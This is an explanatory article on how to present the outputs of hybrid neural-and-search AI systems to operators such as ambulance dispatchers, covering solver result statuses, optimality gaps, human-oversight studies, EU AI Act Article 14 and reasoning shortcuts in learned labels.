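# Presenting the computed results of hybrid AI systems to the people who decide

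## What a hybrid system computes and what its answer guarantees

A hybrid AI system, which researchers call neurosymbolic, combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network, trained on examples, turns images, sensor readings or text into statements about the world. The search procedure then works through the possibilities those statements allow and returns a plan, a best value, or the conclusion that no solution exists. The person who receives the result, such as an ambulance dispatcher or a network engineer, has to decide whether to act on it and can rarely repeat the computation. How best to present the result depends on what the computation has established, which is often less than a word like "optimal" suggests.

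In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet describe the field as the engineering of interfaces between learned models and explicit symbols with defined operations, such as logic, programs and constraint solvers. In a cascade, the network runs first and a symbolic search uses its output. In another arrangement, the search controls the process and calls the network as a subroutine.

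### From raw input to result

In an invented example of the cascade, a dispatcher needs the fastest route to a patient after heavy rain. The raw input is a set of aerial images. A neural network labels each road segment open or flooded, with a probability. Each label is a perceived fact, meaning a statement about the world that the network produces. Everything else the search needs is in the problem model, which consists of the road map, the travel times, the rule that an ambulance cannot use a flooded road, and the goal of arriving soonest. Three routes lead to the patient, and they share no segments.

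| Route | Travel time | Labels from the network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 minutes | three segments, open at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90 |
| B | 15 minutes | two segments, open at 0.99 each |
| C | 9 minutes | an underpass, flooded at 0.93 |

The search treats each label as true. It rules out route C because of the underpass and returns A, which is three minutes faster than B. It compares the routes without using the probabilities, so a segment that the network labels open at 0.90 counts the same as one at 0.99.

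*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) names the same two parts as central to automated reasoning: a model of the problem and a general-purpose solving mechanism. It also outlines a longer chain for managing a mobile network in which delay must never exceed 25 milliseconds. A learned model predicts the delay over about the next 20 minutes. If it forecasts a violation, a rule-based program looks for the likely cause, a constraint solver finds a new configuration that meets the requirements, and a planner works out the steps to put it in place. An error in the first prediction would affect every later stage.

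A constraint solver takes a list of unknowns and a list of requirements and looks for values that meet all the requirements. Sudoku is the usual small example. In *NeurASP* (2023), a network reads the digits from an image of a puzzle and a solver fills in the rest by the rules. The share of puzzles solved correctly equals the share of boards read correctly, because the solver makes no mistakes when given the right board. The same trained network also works for variants of the puzzle, with only the rules changed.

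A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) describes a widely used planner that searches forward through possible states of the world, using a heuristic (a quick estimate of the distance left to the goal) to choose which state to try next. In a robot, a camera and a network could supply the starting state.

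Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, put the network inside the search. The search tries moves and replies, but there are soon too many lines of play to follow to the end of the game. Where the search stops, a network supplies a learned evaluation, an estimate of how good the position is. The program receives the exact board position as input, so there is little risk of misperception, and the weak point is the estimate.

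### What the search can establish

A search procedure is sound if everything it returns is correct according to the problem model, so each solution meets the requirements and each verdict of impossibility holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it finds a solution whenever the model has one. When a complete search runs to its end without finding a solution, the model has none, but an incomplete search can miss solutions that exist. A person cannot tell from the answer alone whether the search was complete. Anyone with the map can confirm that route A avoids the flooded segments, but they cannot tell from route A whether a faster route exists.

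The result status records what the search has established. Krupke's *Parameters*, a chapter of an online handbook on Google's constraint solver CP-SAT, lists the codes that solver returns when a run ends, and Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* lists the codes for that planner. These codes do not exactly match the five statuses.

| Result status | What the search has established, by its problem model | CP-SAT | Fast Downward |
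|---|---|---|---|
| Proved best | a solution, and that no better one exists | OPTIMAL | 0, plan found |
| Best found so far | a solution; a better one may exist | FEASIBLE | 0, plan found |
| Estimated | a value that rests partly on guesses about what the search did not explore | no code | no code |
| Proved impossible | that no solution meets all requirements | INFEASIBLE | 11, provably unsolvable |
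| Undecided when time ran out | neither a solution nor a proof that none exists | UNKNOWN | 23, out of time |

CP-SAT also has a code for an incorrectly specified model, which is meant for the programmer. The planner uses one code for the first two rows, so the reader must know which search method was chosen to tell whether the plan is optimal. The planner's code 12 means that the search ended without finding a solution. Such a run belongs in the last row even if it ended before the time limit.

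"Best found so far" covers everything from a nearly perfect solution to a poor one. Some planners, as Linköping University's *Running Planners* explains, produce a first plan and go on improving it until the user interrupts. To say how much improvement could remain, a solver keeps a second number, the bound. For a cost to be minimised this is a lower bound, a value below which the solver has proved that no solution can lie. The optimality gap is the distance between the two as a share of the best solution found. If the best solution found costs 12 and the lower bound is 10, then

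gap = (12 − 10) / 12 = 16.7%.

The true optimum lies between 10 and 12, and may well be 12. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* notes that the company's solver can find the best solution early, at a gap of 40%, say, and spend the rest of the run proving that it is optimal. In a log that Krupke reproduces, for example, the solver found a solution of cost 14 within about a hundredth of a second, when its lower bound was 8, a gap of 43%. It spent the rest of the 2.98-second run proving that no better solution existed.

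The reported gap can mislead in two ways. First, solvers calculate it differently. According to a reply in a Gurobi support thread, *Weird result in GAP with negative best objective values*, Gurobi divides by the best value found, GAMS by the larger of that value and the bound, SCIP by the smaller of the two, and BARON by the bound. A best value of 12 and a bound of 10 therefore give a gap of 16.7% in Gurobi and GAMS but 20% in SCIP and BARON. Second, a solver can call a result optimal before the gap reaches zero. Gurobi's *MIPGap* explains that the solver stops "with an optimal result" once the gap falls below a set limit, by default 0.01%. On a 12-minute route, that is less than a tenth of a second, which is too little to matter. With the limit set to 5%, the solver can call the route optimal when the gap is almost 36 seconds.

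### Why "exhaustive" is often untrue

Developers often describe search as exhaustive, and it can be, in the sense that it has examined or ruled out every possibility. For example, if a partial route already takes 13 minutes and the search has found a complete route that takes 12, it can skip every continuation of the partial route without missing a faster one. This kind of pruning is safe because a proof rules out everything the search skips.

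Time limits are the most common reason why it falls short. CP-SAT could run indefinitely on a large problem, so Krupke advises setting a limit and typically starts with one between 60 and 300 seconds. With two or more parallel workers, the solver also runs heuristic methods, such as changing a few variables of the current solution to look for a better one. These methods are good at finding solutions, but they can't tell when they have covered every possibility, so on their own they need a time limit to stop.

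Other searches prune without a proof. A planner may try only the actions that its heuristic selects, or discard a state because the heuristic wrongly marks it as a dead end. It can then run out of states to try even though a solution exists in the part it discarded.

This has confused users. In *Newbe question about searches*, Trappmann (2021) had given Fast Downward ten hours to solve a sliding puzzle that he knew could be solved in fewer than 80 steps. The best plan it found had 112 steps, and along the way several searches printed "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" Helmert replied that the planner was running a series of methods and that, after the first success, each was restricted to finding a better plan. Many of these methods do not guarantee optimality, so the message meant only that one particular method could find no improvement. The planner also splits the total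 time among its methods, so one with a 1% share of the ten hours gets six minutes.

The developers took up the problem in February 2026 in *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness*, an issue opened in the planner's tracker by a developer named gabi. One developer noted that the printed line is incorrect for incomplete searches and potentially misleading for searches with a cost limit. Another proposed replacing it with three messages, "Search terminated without finding a solution", "no solution exists", and "no solution for cost bound 42 exists". The exit codes had the opposite problem, because they could understate a result. The documentation ties code 11, provably unsolvable, to a single search method, so a complete search of another kind could prove a task unsolvable and still end with the weaker code 12. To fix this, the developers had to work out, component by component,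 which configurations are complete. A display built on top of a solver cannot recover that information if the solver does not supply it.

Game programs stop searching at a certain depth and rely only on a learned evaluation for what lies beyond it. "The best move, looking twelve moves ahead" may accurately describe the result of such a search, but the result's status is "estimated", however many positions the program has examined.

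### The condition on every guarantee

Even a sound, complete and finished search guarantees the status it reports for a result only if the perceived facts are true and the problem model is right. Weld and Bansal (2018) write in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, "One can't trust a proof that is based on (possibly) incorrect premises." The action descriptions that planning algorithms search over also contain assumptions, and goals are usually incomplete, so a formally correct plan may still be disastrous.

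In the dispatcher's case, the condition can fail in several ways. If a segment of route A is under water, the ambulance has to turn back. If the underpass is dry, route A is still usable but takes three minutes longer than necessary. If the map omits the weight limit of a bridge along route A, the route may be unusable even though every label is true. In all these cases, "proved best" accurately described the search.

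Krupke warns that bounds, too, apply to the optimisation model and can give a false sense of quality, because the model and the data are usually imperfect. If the travel times used are off by a fifth, a solution with an optimality gap of 0.01% may still be far from the best one in practice.

In *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving* (2020), a classifier reads the digits of a sudoku from an image and a solver completes the puzzle. The goal is for the solution computed from the predicted digits to equal the solution computed from the true digits. The solver can guarantee only that its output follows from the digits it receives, so whether the two solutions match depends on the classifier.

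Sometimes, though, the rules expose a misreading. In sudoku, for example, two 7s in one row cannot both be right. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained to read handwritten digits and learn the rules of sudoku together. Its digit reader was about 1% less accurate than competing ones, which meant far fewer correctly filled grids when the solver had to accept every reading. But the system had learned the rules properly, so the solver could correct misreadings that broke them. It cannot detect a misreading that breaks no rule. Sudoku's rules make misreadings easier to catch because they tie every cell to twenty others. The ambulance map has no such rules. If a flooded road is labelled "open", the map is still consistent, and the search will route traffic over that road without warning.

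Shields are filters that block a system's forbidden actions while it runs. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note that the guarantees of shields depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. They add that a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the formal specification captures it faithfully and the system uses each symbol in its intended sense. A system can give right answers while using symbols in unintended senses, a fault known as a reasoning shortcut.

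All this makes results harder to explain, as Weld and Bansal recognised early. They argued that people can often spot the problem in a short plan by reading it, but that a large search space overwhelms them, and it is unclear how to summarise a whole branch of a search in a few words. They expected systems that combine deep search with machine learning, such as AlphaGo, to pose further difficulties because the two interact. They gave this one sentence and no experiment, so it is best read as a forecast.

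The ambulance example suggests why they were probably right. Changing the underpass's label from flooded to open changes the answer from A to C, but changing either of B's segments to flooded leaves the answer at A. So the network's confidence in a label doesn't indicate how much the answer depends on that label, and even a detailed record of the search contains no evidence about whether the label is true. Marra and colleagues similarly note that explanations drawn from the symbolic half of a system can be faithful to the reasoning without explaining how the network arrived at its symbols.

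## Deciding what the person must judge and what the screen shows first

The first step in designing a display is to write down what the person can do with the result. Developers of explanation methods often skip this step. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post about a paper by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, notes that modern methods describe how a model turns inputs into outputs, with little attention to how people will use the description. The researchers argue that an explanation should have a specific purpose, such as supporting a clinical decision or debugging a model, and that evaluators should judge it by that purpose.

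### The person's decision

A person who receives a computed result can usually accept it, amend it, reject it, ask for more information or pass the decision on. In the flood example, the dispatcher can send the ambulance along route A, or correct a label, such as marking the underpass as dry, and run the search again. They can also pick a route themselves, radio a crew near a doubtful road, or hand the case to a supervisor. Each action needs its own support on the screen. The screen must let the dispatcher change a single fact to amend the result, and it must show how much worse the next best route is so that they can reject the result safely.

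The time available determines which of these actions are realistic. Suppose the dispatcher could ask someone to look at the underpass. Route C saves three minutes if the underpass is dry, but the network's estimate of that probability is only 7%, so the average saving is 0.07 × 3 = 0.21 minutes, or about 13 seconds. If that estimate is right, holding the ambulance for a one-minute radio call would lose more time than it saves on average. A network engineer with 20 minutes before a forecast fault can check far more.

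The designer also has to list what the person knows that the system does not. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) attributes four strengths to people: contextual knowledge, handling difficult cases, accountability, and deciding when to override an output. A dispatcher may have heard from a crew that drove down one of the roads five minutes ago, or may know that a street market blocks another on Saturdays. Adding a person does not always help. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 experiments in which, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks and where the system alone outperformed the person. A display should therefore direct people's attention to the points they know more about than the system does.

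Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, distinguishes the judgements people make about the world, such as which disease a patient has, from their judgements about whether a decision aid's reasoning is sound. With a hybrid system, the person can rarely check the search itself, so the screen has to support the judgements they can make unaided: whether the perceived facts are true, whether the problem model omits something important, and whether the result status is good enough for the decision at hand.

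### Operators, developers and those who answer for the outcome

Different people need different information about the same result. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes the end users of a planning system from the developers who write its problem model and those who write its search algorithm. A picture of the search tree helps algorithm developers find bugs. End users and model developers get more from explanations in terms of the model, such as which action makes a later one possible.

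The dispatcher is an end user, or operator. If the map lacks a bridge's weight limit, the dispatcher needs a way to avoid the bridge now, while the person who wrote the problem model needs a report of the missing limit so that the map can be corrected. One screen cannot serve both well. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) compares this to a physician who explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and more technically to a colleague.

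Those accountable for the outcome, such as the head of the ambulance service, usually see the case later. They need a record of what the screen displayed, which facts and which version of the map the search used, and what the dispatcher did. This record also affects the dispatcher. Physicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a system, especially if the patient's file preserved its recommendation. It would be sensible to let the dispatcher add a few words explaining an override, so that the record contains more than the system's recommendation.

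### Recommending one answer

A single recommendation is quick to read and makes clear what the system proposes. Some physicians in the same interviews found risk levels hard to interpret on their own. Faced with "medium risk", one would ask, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

Mastrianni and colleagues then tested recommendations on 35 trauma providers, people who treat severe injuries under time pressure. The participants watched 12 simulated cases and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had to decide within 30 seconds of the end of the spoken report. In some cases they had no support, in others they had a display that collected the patient's data during the report, and in the rest the display also showed a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the system and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

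With data and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With data alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which is compatible with no effect (0.79 to 1.98). Neither display slowed people down. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that adding the recommendation improved decisions. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the system had a recommendation, the participant had already answered and moved on before it appeared, so people may decide before they see information that appears late on a screen.

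The objection to recommendations is that they change how people weigh evidence. Miller attributes much of the trouble to fixation, in which a person looks for support for one option and neglects the others. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured a related effect with 290 participants, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI support was right 70% of the time. The researchers calculated how much evidence each person required before accepting a theme:

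c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes the person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of false ones has a c of about 0, while someone who accepts 50% and 2% has a c of about 1. The two people are about equally good at telling real themes from false ones, but the second demands more evidence.

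Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but c did. Compared with no AI support, c fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, by 0.34 with a recommendation plus an explanation, and by 0.21 when participants could explore alternative interpretations alongside the recommendation. It did not change significantly when participants saw evidence without a recommendation, though they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation.

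The shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias is not always harmful. Their participants were very cautious at baseline, with a c of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards the neutral point. Whether that is good depends on which error does more harm. For a dispatcher, accepting a flooded road as open is usually worse than taking a needless three-minute detour, so a lower standard of evidence for "open" would be dangerous. The result also suggests that placing alternatives beside a recommendation does not by itself restore a person's independent standard. Having people commit to a judgement before they see the answer is another possible remedy, but it has its own drawbacks.

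### Offering a short list

A short list keeps several options in view. For a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, Miller proposes highlighting the three likely ones without recommending one. This narrows the choice and may reduce fixation on a single diagnosis.

The value of such a list depends heavily on what the reader can check. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme readers, an expert who recognises the right answer whenever the list contains it and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If a list of four options contains the right answer 95% of the time, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser about 24%. Real people fall somewhere in between, and nobody knows in advance where. Conformal prediction, a popular way of producing such lists, guarantees how often they contain the right answer on average. In *Conformal Prediction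 and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that its value for human decisions remains unclear because this guarantee has no clear connection to what decision makers want or how they use the list.

The search has proved route A fastest, so the only reason to show the dispatcher another route is that a perceived fact may be false or the map incomplete. The alternatives should depend on different facts from the first choice. If three 12-minute routes all cross the same doubtful road, a single flood there would close all of them. Route B is slower than A but shares no segment with it, so it can serve as a fallback.

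### Giving evidence about the person's own idea

Miller proposes what he calls evaluative AI, in which the person suggests an option before the system responds. He illustrates it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. When he asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. These stated preferences are weak evidence, since Miller also expects evaluative designs to take more mental effort and to be less popular in use.

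His better argument draws on how experts decide. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on a first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. A contrastive explanation, which gives the reasons the recommended option beats another, is of little help to such people because it contains no evidence against the recommendation.

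Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 lay people who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. For each feature x of a house and each price range h, their system computed a weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

If old houses made up 60% of the low-priced group and 20% of the rest, being old would count in favour of "low", with a weight of log 3. A feature more common in the other groups would count against "low". One set of participants saw the system's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction.

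| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|
| Went along with the system when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Departed from the system when it was right | 18% | 24% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Participants who saw all the evidence also had better-calibrated confidence. But the researchers had chosen the houses so that the system was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If people kept following correct and incorrect advice at the same rates, the evidence display would produce fewer correct answers once the system was wrong less than about 24% of the time, because people would lose more by rejecting correct advice than they gained by avoiding errors. Those rates would probably change as errors became rarer, so the 24% figure is only a rough guide.

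For one house in the experiment, the evidence strongly favoured "medium" and opposed "high", and every participant chose "medium", although the price was high. Evidence from a mistaken model misleads people as a mistaken recommendation does. In a hybrid system, if the network has labelled a flooded road as open, the evidence shown for and against every route that uses the road will contain the same error.

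One advantage of using a search procedure in the evaluative role is that it can test a proposal exactly against the problem model. The dispatcher could propose route C and learn that it takes nine minutes but uses an underpass labelled as flooded. None of these three experiments tested people on a computed plan, so the benefit for hybrid systems is still a conjecture.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. That fits an engineer about to reconfigure a mobile network. Dispatching is frequent and urgent, so a recommendation with one independent fallback is a more reasonable starting point, provided the facts behind the recommendation are easy to see.

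### The first screen

The first screen should give the answer, its status in plain words, the facts it depends on, the nearest alternatives and what would change the answer. The dispatcher's screen could read as follows, with invented road names.

| Place on the screen | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer | Route A: 12 minutes, by Station Road, Park Street and Weir Lane |
| Status | Fastest route on this map if the road conditions below are right |
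| Facts it rests on | Station Road, Park Street and Weir Lane open; underpass flooded. From aerial images taken at 14:10. Least certain: Weir Lane |
| Nearest alternatives | Route B: 15 minutes, avoids all these roads. Route C: 9 minutes, but uses the flooded underpass |
| What would change it | If any road on route A is flooded, take route B. If the underpass is open, route C is fastest |

Below this, buttons let the dispatcher send the crew along route A, choose another route, mark a road as open or flooded and search again, request a check, or pass the case on.

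The answer comes first because the dispatcher may act within seconds. The status comes next, since calling a route "fastest" without stating the condition would overstate what the search has established. The screen then lists only the facts that would change the answer if they were false, so it omits the labels for route B's two roads. Naming the least certain road shows the dispatcher where to look, though how best to show the probabilities is a separate problem. The last line pairs each doubt with an action.

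Clinicians' stated preferences give these choices some support. Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians, of whom 17 wanted to see the recommended treatment, 15 the patient's probability of needing it, and 15 the patient data that the model had used. From interviews, the researchers drew three design rules: highlight abnormal values, show how values change over time, and keep the display concise. On the dispatcher's screen, the first two rules would mean making the flooded underpass stand out and marking any road whose label has changed since the previous images.

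The status line needs different words for each kind of result. If the search stopped at its time limit, the line might read "Best route found so far; no route can take less than 11 minutes", which gives the solver's lower bound in a unit the dispatcher uses. If the answer relies on a learned evaluation, the line could read "Best by estimate; not searched to the end". If the search has proved that there is no route, "No open route on this map" should replace the answer, with the roads that block the way shown underneath. That message has to look clearly different from "No route found in time; one may exist", because proof that there is no route is a reason to consider a helicopter, while running out of time may only mean that the search needs another minute.

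### What belongs on a second level

The second level can hold the aerial images, the labels for route B, the full list of rules, the solver's log, and the network's training and test results. An operator needs most of this only after something on the first screen has looked wrong. The images should be one tap away, because the dispatcher can judge them unaided. The log can be further down, since it mainly helps developers. Chakraborti and colleagues make the same point about certificates proving that a planning task has no solution, which can be so complicated that they suit developers and checking software better than end users.

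Only 3 of the 19 surveyed physicians wanted the display to explain how the model had been developed, and only 3 wanted it to show how well the model performed. Yet in the later experiment, some participants distrusted the recommendations partly because they knew nothing about the system's training. Putting this information on a second level of the display keeps it available without slowing down people who don't want it. It can also go into training sessions, where operators have time to read it.

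The first level should include any fact that would change the decision. If the images are three hours old and it has rained since, the dispatcher has to see that beside the answer.

### Article 14 as a checklist

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Designers can also use the list to check a system where the law does not apply.

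| The overseer must be able to | A way to meet it on the dispatcher's screen |
|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | the condition in the status line, and a warning when images are old or missing |
| (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | the line on what would change the answer, together with training |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | plain words for each result status |
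| (d) decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | other routes that take no more clicks than route A |
| (e) intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | a button that halts automatic rerouting and leaves the crew on the last confirmed route |

The law divides the work of oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, here the ambulance service. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

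These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission's consolidated text of that date labels the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 14 has no such label. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The original general date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. A provider of dispatch software must first establish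 whether its product falls under Annex III.

Item (b) is the hardest to satisfy with a screen. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance, and that the duty to enable awareness is difficult to enforce. A banner that warns of automation bias might satisfy the wording, but a dispatcher with 20 calls waiting would have no time to check Weir Lane. The ambulance service largely controls staffing and workload, so the provider cannot meet this item through the display alone.

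## Showing what the network perceived so that it can be checked

If the network labels Weir Lane open when it is under water, the search still returns route A. A dispatcher who checked the derivation line by line would find no faulty step, because the mistake is in one of the facts the derivation starts from. Only the aerial image shows the water, so the display has to get the dispatcher to look at the image.

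The same thing can happen when the network supplies numbers. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini et al., 2025) uses a test task in which a network looks at a picture of terrain and estimates how hard each cell of a grid is to cross. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then computes the easiest route from one corner to the other. If the network mistook a swamp for a meadow, the algorithm would return the easiest route according to the wrong estimates, which might not be the easiest route across the real terrain.

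### Label, evidence, correction, new result

The first step is to show each decisive label next to the evidence it came from. For Weir Lane, the display shows the label "open" beside a cut-out of the aerial image, with the road outlined and the time it was taken. For a water gauge, it shows the reading and the threshold, such as "12 cm at 14:05; counts as flooded above 30 cm". Picking out the decisive labels needs a separate method.

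The cut-out should show the part of the image that the network used. This is easy if the network labels each road from a separate cut-out. If it processes the whole image at once, the display can still show the right road, but the label may be based on something elsewhere in the image. How the developers build the network therefore matters to the designer of the display.

The dispatcher also needs a way to correct the label with one tap, choosing between "open", "flooded" and "can't tell". Marra and colleagues point out that such corrections work only if people understand the labels and can act on them. A dispatcher can do both with "open" but not with "surface class 4". The screen should show where a corrected label came from, as in "flooded (dispatcher, 14:22)". It should also prompt the dispatcher to check the label again when new images arrive, because the water level may have changed.

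The search then runs again, and the screen shows what changed: "Route B, 15 minutes, replaces route A, 12 minutes, because Weir Lane is flooded." If the dispatcher instead marks one of route B's roads as flooded, the screen should confirm that route A is still fastest. Otherwise they may wonder whether the system registered the correction. The old answer should stay visible until they accept the new one, so that they can undo an accidental entry.

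A dispatcher's correction can be wrong too. If the dispatcher marks the underpass as dry when it isn't, the search still returns route C. Marra and colleagues note that developers can also use corrections to retrain the network so that it stops repeating an error. Having someone review the corrections first would be safer, since dispatchers make them in a hurry.

### Right answers from wrong labels

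A mislabelled road is usually an isolated error, but a network can also mislabel things systematically while every final answer stays right. This can happen because developers often train hybrid systems using only the right final answer for each image, since labelling every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive. Training adjusts the network until the rules, applied to its labels, produce that answer, but it doesn't ensure that the network uses the label "pedestrian" for pedestrians.

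The result can be a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the car's network has learned to label pedestrians as red lights and vice versa. Someone later installs the same network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

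| What is on the road | Labels from the swapped network | Ordinary rule, either network | Emergency rule, correct labels | Emergency rule, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | pedestrian | stop | go | **stop** |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

Under the ordinary rule, the swapped network produces the right action in all four rows, but its stated reason is false in two of them. For example, the car stops for a pedestrian but reports a red light. Under the emergency rule, the ambulance waits needlessly at a red light and drives on when a pedestrian is in the road.

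The swap is only one of many shortcuts that this rule allows. An empty road must get the labels "no pedestrian, no red light", because any other pair would stop the car. Each of the other three scenes can get any of the three pairs that lead to "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of labelling the scenes with every action right, and 26 of them are wrong. Marconato and colleagues give the general formula. If g stands for the true facts of a scene, α(g) for the labels that the network gives it, and β for the rules, then

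number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every training scene g) − 1.

Accuracy on final answers therefore cannot reveal a shortcut. The table already contains every possible scene, so testing on more scenes of the same kind would not tell the two networks apart. Noise-free data would not help either.

Networks do learn such shortcuts, at least on benchmarks. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The only training signal was whether the two digits differed, and a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets that right every time. The network solved the task in all 20 training runs, but in 11 it had learned to swap the digits. It is harder to say how often this happens in deployed systems, as Marconato and colleagues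 acknowledge.

They also concede that shortcuts do no harm if all that matters is a correct answer that obeys the rules. That holds as long as the rules and conditions stay the same and nobody reads the labels, so it does not hold for a display that asks people to check the labels.

The display can also expose the problem, since "red light" next to a picture of a pedestrian is easy to notice. But if the person corrects the label and the search runs again, the answer is still "stop", so the correction looks unimportant. Developers should therefore collect corrections that don't change the answer, because several of the same kind point to a fault that the accuracy figures cannot show.

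The dispatcher's network could have the same fault if its developers had trained it only on which roads were closed. Floods and fallen trees both close roads, so it could confuse the two and still be right about every closure. The confusion would become dangerous once the service bought a vehicle that can drive through shallow water.

### Why the network's confidence gives no warning

A network in this position often cannot indicate low confidence, because many systems compute a separate probability for each label and multiply them, as if the facts were independent. This assumption makes the calculation much faster.

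Take the scene with only a pedestrian. The training answers cannot settle whether the right label is "pedestrian" or "red light", so a well-calibrated network would give each possibility 50%. With separate probabilities, it would have to set both labels to 0.5. Multiplying then gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that neither is there, which means a 25% chance of "go" in a scene where the training answer is "stop". Training penalises that. If p and r are the probabilities of the two labels, the probability of stopping is

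1 − (1 − p)(1 − r),

and this equals 1 only if p or r equals 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards certainty about one of the labels, and nothing in the data determines which. The dispatcher or driver then sees a wrong label with a confidence close to 100%.

van Krieken and colleagues prove that networks of this type can represent the ambiguity only in rare cases. On the digit task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 55 percentage points. Two networks that could represent dependence between the digits, trained to spread their probability over all the readings that fitted the answer, reduced the gap to 7 and 10 points. They still got more than 99% of the final answers right.

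Other researchers had argued that assuming independence is harmless, but van Krieken and colleagues reply that the test problem behind that argument contains no shortcuts. On that problem, the independent network identified 99.9% of the digits, while the two alternatives identified 76% and 89%. The second alternative also reached 99.9% when the researchers trained it only to get the final answers right, so dropping the assumption does not by itself cause the loss. With that training, though, it was as overconfident as the independent network on the task that has a shortcut. Marra and colleagues add that independence is a modelling choice that many hybrid systems avoid, and that these results apply only to systems that assume it. A buyer can ask the supplier whether its system assumes independence.

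### Testing whether the rules fix the labels

The rules and the training examples largely determine whether shortcuts are possible, so developers can look for them before training. In an extreme case from Marra and colleagues, a network is given images of three digits and trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy that rule by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

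*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a solver to check whether the rules allow unintended names for the groups a network has formed. Suppose a network sorts images into four groups, which should be named 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The rules require the names of the first and fourth groups to add up to 3, and likewise those of the second and third. Given these rules and the intended naming, the solver searches for any other way to assign the four names that fits the rules. It finds seven, including 0, 2, 1, 3. If it found none, that would prove that the rules allow only the intended naming.

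The same analysis shows how many labelled examples developers need to identify the correct naming. Two are enough here, because learning that the first group is 0 leaves two of the eight namings, and learning that the second is 1 leaves only the correct one. In the worst case, developers have to ask about every ambiguous group.

Takemura and colleagues show that testing only whether any two names can trade places can miss other ways to rearrange the names. For example, if the rules require each of three groups to come one step after the previous one, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again, no two names can trade places, but all three can rotate together, from 0, 1, 2 to 1, 2, 0.

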